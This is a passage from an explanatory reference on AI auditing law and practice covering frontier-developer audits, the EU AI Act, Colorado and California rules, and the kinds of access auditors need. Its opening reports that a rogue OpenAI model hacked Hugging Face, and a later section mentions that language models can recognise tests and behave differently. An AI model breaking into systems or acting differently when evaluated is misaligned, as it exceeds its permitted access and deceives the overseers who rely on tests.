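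Concern about what models do on their own grew in July 2026, when members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill followed a hack by a rogue OpenAI model. The model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An audit of a hiring or lending system would not test whether its underlying model could break into another company's computers.

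Deployers often can't fix the problems they find, either. The warehouse company can lower its cut-off, have people read more applications or stop using the screener, but it can't retrain a rented model. When a developer fixes a model, the fix also reaches every customer at once, as happened when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

The cost argument for auditing the model is that it avoids repeated work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 employers buy the same screener and each pays $50,000 for a full audit that includes the parser and the language model. Together they pay $100 million, and 2,000 auditors examine the same parser. If one audit of the shared parts cost $1 million and each employer then paid $5,000 to check its own cut-off and outcomes, the total would be $11 million. Brundage and colleagues expect shared audits of developers to help most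 when customers lack the expertise to evaluate a frontier model themselves.

They go further, arguing that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model beneath it. This is persuasive for predictions, because an auditor who wants to know how a screener will treat an unusual résumé next year needs to know something about the model and its developer's plans for it. It is less persuasive for past results. If an employer's complete records show that 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women passed, the count is just as reliable if the model is unaudited. A clean audit of the model also would not have predicted the effect of the careers page.

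Frontier auditing is also at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lightest audit takes a few weeks or months and uses an API and some internal documents, so the auditor must take much of what the company says on trust. They considered this level achievable in January 2026, and thought that a deeper audit, involving months of interviews and access to records, could be ready by the middle of the year. The two most demanding levels were not yet feasible, and only the top one could rule out significant deception by the company. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and could gain work from such a system, helped to write or review the proposal. Their involvement is a reason to examine its claims about demand with some care, although it does not affect the argument about internal use.

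### Whether proposals have moved toward deployment

In 2026, the most detailed new audit requirements in the United States covered frontier developers, while the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Both developments count against a general shift from regulating models to regulating their uses, which Newsom's veto, Colorado's law on consequential decisions and the high-risk part of the AI Act could suggest.

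California soon departed from the veto's reasoning by enacting SB 53, which again selects models by computing power. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois became the third state when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. All three laws use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but only Illinois requires an outside audit. Dougherty (2026) reported in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald.

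The Illinois audit applies to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Levi and colleagues note that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

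The Act gives auditors a weak criterion because it lists ten topics that a framework has to cover but sets no maximum level of risk. A company could therefore adopt lax thresholds, follow them and receive a clean report. State officials also have a right only to the redacted version, which makes it harder for them to judge whether the auditor was thorough. Still, the Act covers developers' internal use of their models, which no deployer-level rule can do. Developers must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

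According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a provision of the Illinois law reserves the regulation of AI to the state and overrides local rules. This could restrict audits of use. For example, Chicago probably could not copy New York City's requirement to audit hiring tools, even though the rest of the Act does not concern hiring.

The FRONTIER Act would create a national version. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* gives preventing a patchwork of state rules as one aim. The bill sorts frontier developers by size over the previous three years:

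- A large developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need an annual outside audit of compliance with its own published framework, which would have to meet federal minimum requirements.
- A very large developer has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier, which could examine its records at any time and would judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

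The verifier must do more than check whether a company ran the tests it promised. It must also judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. There is no established method for weighing the benefits of a general-purpose model against a small chance of mass death, so two competent verifiers could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

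Congress has not passed the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported the company's support in September 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by the middle of that month. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

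Some companies have given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only an ordinary user's access, and those with more worked under confidential contracts that often let the developer influence what they published. The 2026 arrangements go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes six METR employees who have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but may not veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.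 Both companies chose their assessors, and no statute requires either to continue.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Outside checking of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted | Annual audit from 2028 |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Enacted | No audit requirement |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Standards and a registry for auditors, covered in a later section |
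| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | A state commission studies whether to license auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's outside assessors | Voluntary | Terms set by agreement with each company |

The Illinois law requires developers to undergo third-party audits, but the California and Virginia measures do not. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, presents all three as a common foundation for such audits.

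Oversight has moved later in a model's life, which may explain some of the talk about deployment. SB 1047 sought to make developers put safeguards in place before a catastrophe. The Illinois audit recurs every year, and the FRONTIER Act's verifier would continue monitoring after release. But both still place the duty on the developer and focus on catastrophic harm. Requiring checks on a model after release does not protect a rejected job applicant unless someone also examines the employer's hiring results.

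### Dividing the duties

Brundage and colleagues favour a layered approach in which audits of frontier developers sit alongside checks of particular high-risk uses. They leave open who would do what at the lower layer. A workable rule is to give each duty to the party that controls the part in question or holds the evidence about it. For the invented screener, that produces the following division:

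| Party | Duties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Test for dangerous abilities, secure the weights, report on internal use, identify model versions and announce changes | Nobody else can examine the model before release or reliably notice a replacement |
| Vendor | Test the parser, prompt and model together at a range of cut-offs, and pool results across customers | Every customer shares these parts, and small employers have too few applicants |
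| Warehouse company | Keep applications, scores and outcomes, admit an outside auditor, and change or suspend the screener if it fails | It sets the cut-off and can stop using the product the same day |
| Regulator | Compare audits of the same product across employers | An auditor normally sees one employer at a time |

Dividing duties between suppliers and deployers fails if deployers can't get the evidence they need from suppliers. An employer with a legal duty to explain a gap may be unable to do so if the vendor can refuse to reveal the prompt. An audit law for deployers must therefore require suppliers to provide specified evidence, such as the model version and test results, and should require deployers to stop using a system if its supplier refuses.

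If the FRONTIER Act passed, American drafters would have to word these supplier duties carefully, because it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports about frontier risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of laws the clause targets. A state rule on bias testing appears to fall outside the ban, since bias is not a catastrophic risk. But the bill expressly protects state rules on use only if they place no substantive duties on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release. It also counts as a developer any company that builds or trains a model of any size for others, so a vendor that trained its own model would be included. A state could reduce the legal risk by placing the audit duty on the employer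 and allowing it to use the product only if the vendor supplies the evidence.

Even a well-enforced law on developers would miss most of the decisions this reference is about, including those made with the warehouse company's cut-off, a hospital's home-made risk score or a lender's small model. Brundage and colleagues compared their list of risks with 300 recent AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved no frontier system, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm. A single wrongful loan refusal would probably fall into the second group, however much it mattered to the applicant. Their proposal also concentrates on models whose weights remain private. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can run a copy, and no later audit can recall it.

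Audits of use have gaps too. They do not cover a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home, the theft of model weights or a developer's internal experiments. They can also miss errors that many deployers share. Suppose 50 warehouses use the same résumé screener, and each passes an audit that finds equal selection rates for men and women. If the screener misreads one common résumé layout, all 50 reject the same applicants, but each auditor sees only a few unexplained rejections. The vendor might find the pattern by testing pooled data, or a regulator might find it by comparing the warehouses.

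Neither regulating the model nor regulating its use does much about slow changes to society as a whole, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI. Brundage and colleagues leave such risks out of their framework because no single company's conduct accounts for them, and an auditor at one employer would have nothing to measure.

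## Finding which uses no outsider has to check

A law can give a vendor and an employer sensible duties without requiring anyone outside the two companies to check that they perform them. This is rarely explicit in AI laws. They call for "assessments", "reviews" and "audits", and the reader has to work out from the wording who carries out each one.

### Reading a law for one requirement

To find the uses that no outsider has to check, a reader can identify the subject of each sentence in the law that requires someone to examine the system. If the subject is the developer or the deployer, the company is checking itself, whatever the law calls the examination.

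A law can mention third parties without requiring a company to use one. Colorado's 2024 AI act required an impact assessment by the deployer "or a third party contracted by the deployer", so a deployer could have written its own. Similarly, an "independent" auditor can be an employee. California's privacy regulations require some businesses to undergo a cybersecurity audit by an independent auditor, but allow that auditor to be an employee as long as the internal audit team answers to an executive who doesn't run the security programme. ISO would class an audit by an employee as a first-party audit.

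Many laws give a regulator the power to demand documents, but that power is not a duty to have the system checked. An investigation can go deeper than an audit that a company commissions, but it happens only if the regulator decides to open one, and a system that attracts no complaints may run for years without it. Exemptions and start dates also need checking, since either can mean that a duty stated elsewhere in the law does not apply.

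New York City's hiring law bars employers from using certain tools unless an independent auditor has recently checked them for bias. The broader laws in Europe, Colorado and California mostly do not require outside checks.

### The European Union's high-risk list

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk either by being part of a product that other EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or by having an intended use listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain both routes but are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

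The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems that filter job applications, so it covers the hypothetical résumé screener. The essential services entry includes credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, life and health insurance pricing, and emergency patient triage.

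Small differences in purpose decide whether a system is on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies software that sets a health insurance premium as high-risk. It leaves out software that decides whether a claim is valid and how much to pay, even though a patient may lose far more from a refused claim than from a higher premium.

A listed system can also fall outside the high-risk class if it does not materially influence a decision. The Commission's example is a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who must still read the relevant parts before granting or refusing benefits. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains in *High-risk AI systems* that this exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. A screener that scores applicants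 on their work history almost certainly profiles them.

The developer decides for itself whether the exception applies. It has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the document. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. A developer that wrongly exempts its own product may therefore go unnoticed until an official reads the entry and questions it.

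### Who carries out the European assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires developers to use internal control, a procedure that involves no outside body, for every area on the list except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reproduces the steps in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The screener's vendor would check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It would then examine its own technical documentation to judge whether the screener complies, and check that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation.

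No outsider has to read any of this before the vendor sells the screener, and the vendor completes the procedure before the warehouse company picks its cut-off. Some deployers, including public bodies, lenders that score credit, and life and health insurers, must write their own assessment of the effects on people's fundamental rights. An ordinary private employer does not have to write one.

In the European Commission's *Recital 125*, the legislators argued that it was appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience of product safety, and systems outside that field posed different kinds of risk. This is a reasonable argument for a delay, since a firm that certifies lifts has no particular skill in detecting discrimination, and a compulsory certificate from an unqualified assessor could mislead buyers. But it is a weak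 argument for making self-assessment permanent, because assessors have little reason to acquire the skill if nobody has to hire them.

Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other areas without a new act of Parliament. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies, the officially designated outside assessors, have the capacity. The capacity requirement is circular, because no body can yet build up an official record of assessing hiring or credit systems. The 2026 amendment lists the kinds of system for which a body can seek designation, and the only Annex III uses on that list are biometric, although the Commission can also add hiring and credit systems to it.

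Even biometric systems, which identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive characteristics or recognise their emotions, do not always need an outside assessor. A developer that fully applies the relevant harmonised standards (technical standards officially recognised by the EU) may choose internal control. It needs a notified body if those standards are missing or restricted, or if it has applied only part of them, unless official common specifications fill the gap. The amendment's recitals describe the standards as late. If they are still missing when the duties begin, more biometric systems will need an outside assessor.

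AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product, which often involves a notified body. The amendment clarifies that high-risk status alone does not require a manufacturer to use a notified body if product law offers an alternative. If a system is both a regulated product and on the Annex III list, the product procedure applies. A triage tool that diagnoses patients may therefore be a medical device that needs outside assessment, while another tool in the same emergency department that only sets the order of the queue, without any clinical assessment, may need only its developer's own procedure.

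Outsiders do have powers once a system is on the market. National authorities can investigate, and bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain the documentation through those authorities. The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office appoint independent auditors when it supervises a system built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. The invented vendor rents its model from an unrelated company, so a national authority would supervise its screener instead. Deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias, but this permission does not oblige them to look for it.

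### The European delay

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties for uses on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems covered through product law, it set the date at 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities.

A less conspicuous provision, which may matter for longer, exempts systems that were on the market before the new date from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. One of the amendment's recitals extends this exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. If the vendor sells its screener to one employer in November 2027, it could sell the unchanged product to 200 more in 2029 without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private employers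 and lenders.

The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid redesigning the product afterwards. How widely it applies in practice depends on whether changes such as a new language model count as significant, which the later section on changed systems discusses.

### Colorado's first act and the lawsuit against it

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment at least once a year and review each system annually for discrimination. The attorney general could demand the documents. None of these duties involved an independent auditor, but they would have required the warehouse company to examine its screener's effects and keep records that an outsider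 could later test.

The legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. On 9 April, xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. In its complaint, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), the company called the act an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The federal government moved to join the case on 24 April. This was its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

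The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a racial group or one sex without anyone intending it, and by exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

The first of these arguments matters to anyone drafting an audit law, because an impact ratio is a measure of disparate impact. If courts accepted the argument, they might strike down a law that ordered companies to close a gap in selection rates. A law that only required companies to measure and publish the gap would be less vulnerable to this argument, although a company might still object that the law compels it to speak. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues warn in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the intervention could encourage challenges to other states' AI laws.

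No court had ruled on these arguments when the law changed. HR Dive (2026) reported that on 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint motion to pause enforcement. The order gave xAI 28 days to renew or amend its case after the state issued final regulations or passed a replacement law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

### Colorado's replacement act

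Senators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and the governor signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new act drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. This removes most of what the Justice Department had attacked, since the act does not itself require companies to prevent disparate impact.

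The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences a decision about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The warehouse company would have to tell applicants that it uses the screener. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it would have to describe the decision and the screener's part in it, and explain how to ask for more information. The applicant could correct inaccurate personal data and request a review by a trained person with authority to overturn the result, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

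These rights can correct individual mistakes, but they are poor at revealing a pattern. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 80 passed 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women. Each of the 880 rejected women could receive an accurate explanation that her score was too low without learning that women passed at 60 percent of the men's rate. Suppose 5 percent of all rejected applicants ask for a human review and half of them succeed. Another 20 men and 22 women then pass, and the impact ratio rises only from 0.60 to about 0.65.

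The record-keeping duty helps a future auditor less than it could. Deployers must keep, for at least three years, whatever records are reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the act. That means proof of notices and explanations, and possibly version numbers and lists of changes. The act doesn't require employers to record applicants' sex or race, or to keep the scores of successful applicants for comparison.

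The act is stronger on changes to the system. Developers must tell deployers about updates likely to affect a system's outputs in a way that matters for its intended use, which partly addresses the problem of unannounced model changes. The vendor would have to give this notice to the warehouse company. But the AI company behind the language model counts as a developer only if it intended, marketed or contracted for the model to be used in such decisions, and it doesn't count if it didn't actually know about that use. A vendor that rents a general-purpose model may therefore have to tell its customers about changes that its own supplier never disclosed to it.

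Several groups of deployers have lighter duties or none. Most hospitals, clinics and health insurers only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, with extra disclosures when software decides who gets financial assistance. The main duties don't apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. Insurers already subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Lenders can satisfy the explanation duty with the notice that federal credit law already requires, if it contains the same information. A triage system in a Denver hospital would therefore be exempt from nearly all of the act, even though "health-care services" is on the act's list of covered decisions.

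Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That would pay for few investigations of how screeners treat different groups.

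The act gives companies a financial reason to check their systems voluntarily. In a discrimination case under existing state law, courts must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. A contract clause that makes one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct is generally void, so the vendor can no longer sell its screener on terms that make the employer pay for the vendor's mistakes. The strength of this incentive depends on how often rejected applicants sue, and an explanation letter gives them little evidence of discrimination.

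### The argument over Colorado's draft rules

The attorney general published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation.

The central dispute is over when software influences a decision. Under the draft, software is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. The Chamber objects that the presumption would cover a recruiter who independently reached the same view as the software. This is a fair point about causation, but the company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other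 information, and only the company has records of what the recruiter looked at. Without a presumption, an employer could claim that the screener was just one factor among many, and an applicant would have no way to prove otherwise.

Companies and applicants also have opposing interests in disclosure. The draft would treat a person's final score or ranking as personal data, and would require deployers to provide it on request and to name the sources of the data they used. The Chamber argues that disclosed scores could help people reverse-engineer a proprietary model, and that a large company can't trace every supplier of data. But the applicant who scored 66 could learn from these disclosures how close the decision was and where a wrong entry came from.

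Disclosed scores could also give researchers some evidence about the screener, but not enough for an audit, because the act grants these rights only to people who received an adverse outcome. Rejected applicants could pool their scores and still not know how many men and women passed.

The Chamber also asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations. The department said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. As the Chamber points out, that statement doesn't bind future enforcement, so it gives companies little certainty. For applicants, it suggests that careless violations may go unpenalized in the first months.

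### California's privacy rules

California regulates similar decisions through privacy law. Its privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. They apply to businesses that are large or handle a lot of personal data, and cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care.

The rules on automated decisions apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, which is narrower than Colorado's test of material influence. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. At the warehouse company, recruiters rarely open applications below the cut-off, so the rules would probably cover those rejections. If a recruiter met these conditions for every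 application, the rules would not cover the same screener. An auditor would need to observe what recruiters do, because a written policy requiring human review is weak evidence that the review happens.

From 1 January 2027, a business covered by these rules must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how the technology reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out from a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. These conditions are close to audit criteria, but the regulations leave the employer to decide whether its own tool meets them.

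The company also does the risk assessment itself. It must weigh the benefits of using people's data against the risks to their privacy, and must review the assessment at least every three years. It has until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. By 1 April 2028 it must send the agency basic information about the assessments it has completed, and an executive must attest that the company did them. The agency receives the full report only if it or the attorney general asks. Because a regulator could use these filings to choose which companies to examine, California's arrangement is somewhat easier to supervise than Colorado's new act. But the assessment centres on how the company handles personal data, and a company could complete one without calculating a selection rate.

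### Federal efforts to override state laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a process by which the federal government would discourage and challenge state AI laws and might eventually override them with federal law (pre-emption), according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The order set up a litigation task force, and the administration proposed a legislative framework in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The federal intervention in the Colorado case fits this policy.

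The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward pre-emption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order, which directs federal agencies, cannot repeal a state statute. The administration can still ask courts to strike down individual laws, and Congress can override them by statute.

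On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, released a draft bill that would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, leading AI companies would have faced audits twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

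Press accounts differ on which state laws the draft would have frozen. The Tech Times headline refers to state consumer protections in general, while GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a freeze on state laws about AI development. If the freeze covered only development laws, Colorado could still have required an employer to explain a rejection, but its requirement that vendors document their products could have been challenged.

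As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the Colorado or California rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain in place after the November midterm elections, although the new Congress could pass a federal standard. Companies therefore have to prepare for the state dates in the table below.

| Law | Uses covered | Who performs the check | Who sees it | Date it applies |
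|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses other than biometrics | Hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, life and health insurance pricing, emergency triage and others | The developer; some deployers also assess effects on rights | Authorities on request | 2 December 2027, with an exemption for many systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | Remote identification, sorting by sensitive traits, emotion recognition | A notified body, or the developer alone if it fully applies recognised standards | The notified body, if there is one, and authorities on request | 2 December 2027, with the same exemption |
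| EU AI Act, regulated products | Medical devices and other products under EU safety law | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | The notified body, if there is one, and authorities on request | 2 August 2028, with the same exemption |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Work, credit, housing, health care, insurance, education, legal and public services | The deployer or a contractor it chose | The attorney general on request | Due 30 June 2026; a court paused enforcement in April, and SB 26-189 replaces it |
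| Colorado SB 26-189 | Similar decisions, with broad exemptions for health care and insurance | Nobody checks the whole system; the deployer reviews single decisions on request | The affected person gets an explanation; the attorney general can investigate | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Work, financial services, housing, education and health care | The business using the system | The agency gets basic information, and the full assessment on request | 1 January 2027 for automated decisions; 31 December 2027 for assessing older uses |

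## Getting access and measuring a system in use

A company can commission an outside audit even where no law requires one, and the auditor follows the same sequence of steps in either case. The auditor decides exactly what to examine, sets criteria, obtains access, collects evidence, runs tests and reports the results with their uncertainty.

### Fixing the decision, the version and the criteria

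The question "Does the screener treat men and women equally?" could be about any of three decisions at the warehouse company: which applicants score above the cut-off, which applicants the recruiters interview, and which applicants get the job. The answers can differ, so the auditor has to specify which decision the question is about before measuring.

The version and period that an audit covers matter just as much. Suppose women passed at 95 percent of the men's rate for six months, the vendor then replaced the language model, and women passed at 65 percent of the men's rate for the next six. If the number of applicants and the men's rate stayed the same, women passed at 80 percent of the men's rate over the whole year, which hides the failure of the version now in use. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York City's rules for hiring audits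 let an auditor leave out particular periods, as long as the published results disclose the choice. A stricter rule would fix the period in advance, for example from the last change of model to the date of the audit.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) require criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit. Several of these researchers work at BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits in New York. A criterion for robustness, meaning stable behaviour when inputs vary, must also state how much variation the system should tolerate. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of adding a specified amount of noise to images and checking whether a classifier keeps the required accuracy. An equivalent criterion for the screener might be that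 reformatting a résumé from one column to two must not change its score by more than three points.

An auditor can run the tests or check tests that the company has run. Lam and colleagues designed their procedure for checking the company's tests, partly because this saves work and partly because auditors may be poor judges of their own testing. But a company can choose flattering data, and an auditor who sees only the finished analysis may not notice. Auditors have little reason to take that risk with selection rates, because they can quickly recount passes and rejections from the raw records.

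### What each kind of access can show

With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs to a system and see the outputs, but not its internal workings. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least this much. An auditor can't determine how the finished model behaves from its training data or code alone, because the same data and code can produce many different models. Outputs come from the model being audited, and the auditor can use the same test after the vendor changes it.

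They also argue that recruiters could behave better than usual while an auditor watches, whereas a black-box test of software is guaranteed to reflect how it behaves in practice. This is no longer guaranteed for language models that can recognise a test.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes further weaknesses of black-box access. The auditor can't try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, or rely on a language model's own explanation of its decision. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

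White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. The auditor can then search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, or fine-tune it to bring out abilities that don't normally appear. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than the model's answers alone could provide. If a classifier could tell, that would be weaker evidence of pandering, since the internal activity can reflect a user's politics without affecting the answers.

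The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that outputs alone can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. They object to demanding access to the whole development process by default, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny. For the warehouse company's screener, the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Employment records, unlike the model's weights, can show whether women pass less often. The weights become useful if the auditor wants to know why, but only the AI company can provide them.

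| Evidence | What an auditor can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from the auditor's own inputs | How the system responds to chosen cases, including ones that have not yet arisen | How real applicants fared, and failures that nobody thought to test |
| Logs and outcome records | Selection rates, the prompt and cut-off in force, and what recruiters did | The cause of a gap, and anything the company did not record |
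| The model's internals | Whether the model registers a trait and how that affects its answers | The effect of the employer's cut-off and of the recruiters |
| Documents and interviews | Who made each choice and why, and what internal tests found | Whether the system behaves as people describe it |

Drafters of audit laws should avoid the term "grey-box", which sources use for different kinds of access between black-box and white-box. For Brundage and colleagues, it includes a model's written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to possible words. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means the records of a deployed product: logs, system prompts, document stores and traces of the tools that the system used. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party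 auditors and gives assessing model documentation as a sample task. A vendor could therefore satisfy a law requiring "grey-box access" by handing over documents and withholding the logs, which is harder to do if the law lists the items that auditors must receive.

Documents and interviews are most useful for finding out where to look. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides interview questions for everyone from managers to the people a system affects, and a grid for rating each stage of development against good practice. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and reported finding problems specific to each. The evidence is preliminary because they were testing their own method on only two systems. But an interview might well reveal something missing from the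 logs, such as a recruiter's habit of ignoring everyone who scores below 70.

Companies often refuse access, saying it would expose trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce that risk. An auditor can develop a test on a mock version of the model and data, then send it to the company to run on the real ones. The company can also let the auditor run analyses through a controlled connection that prevents copying, or host the auditor in a secure room on its premises. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors handle confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules. Secure on-site work would suit the screener because the most sensitive material is the applicants' files.

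### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

With the employer's records, the auditor can calculate each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

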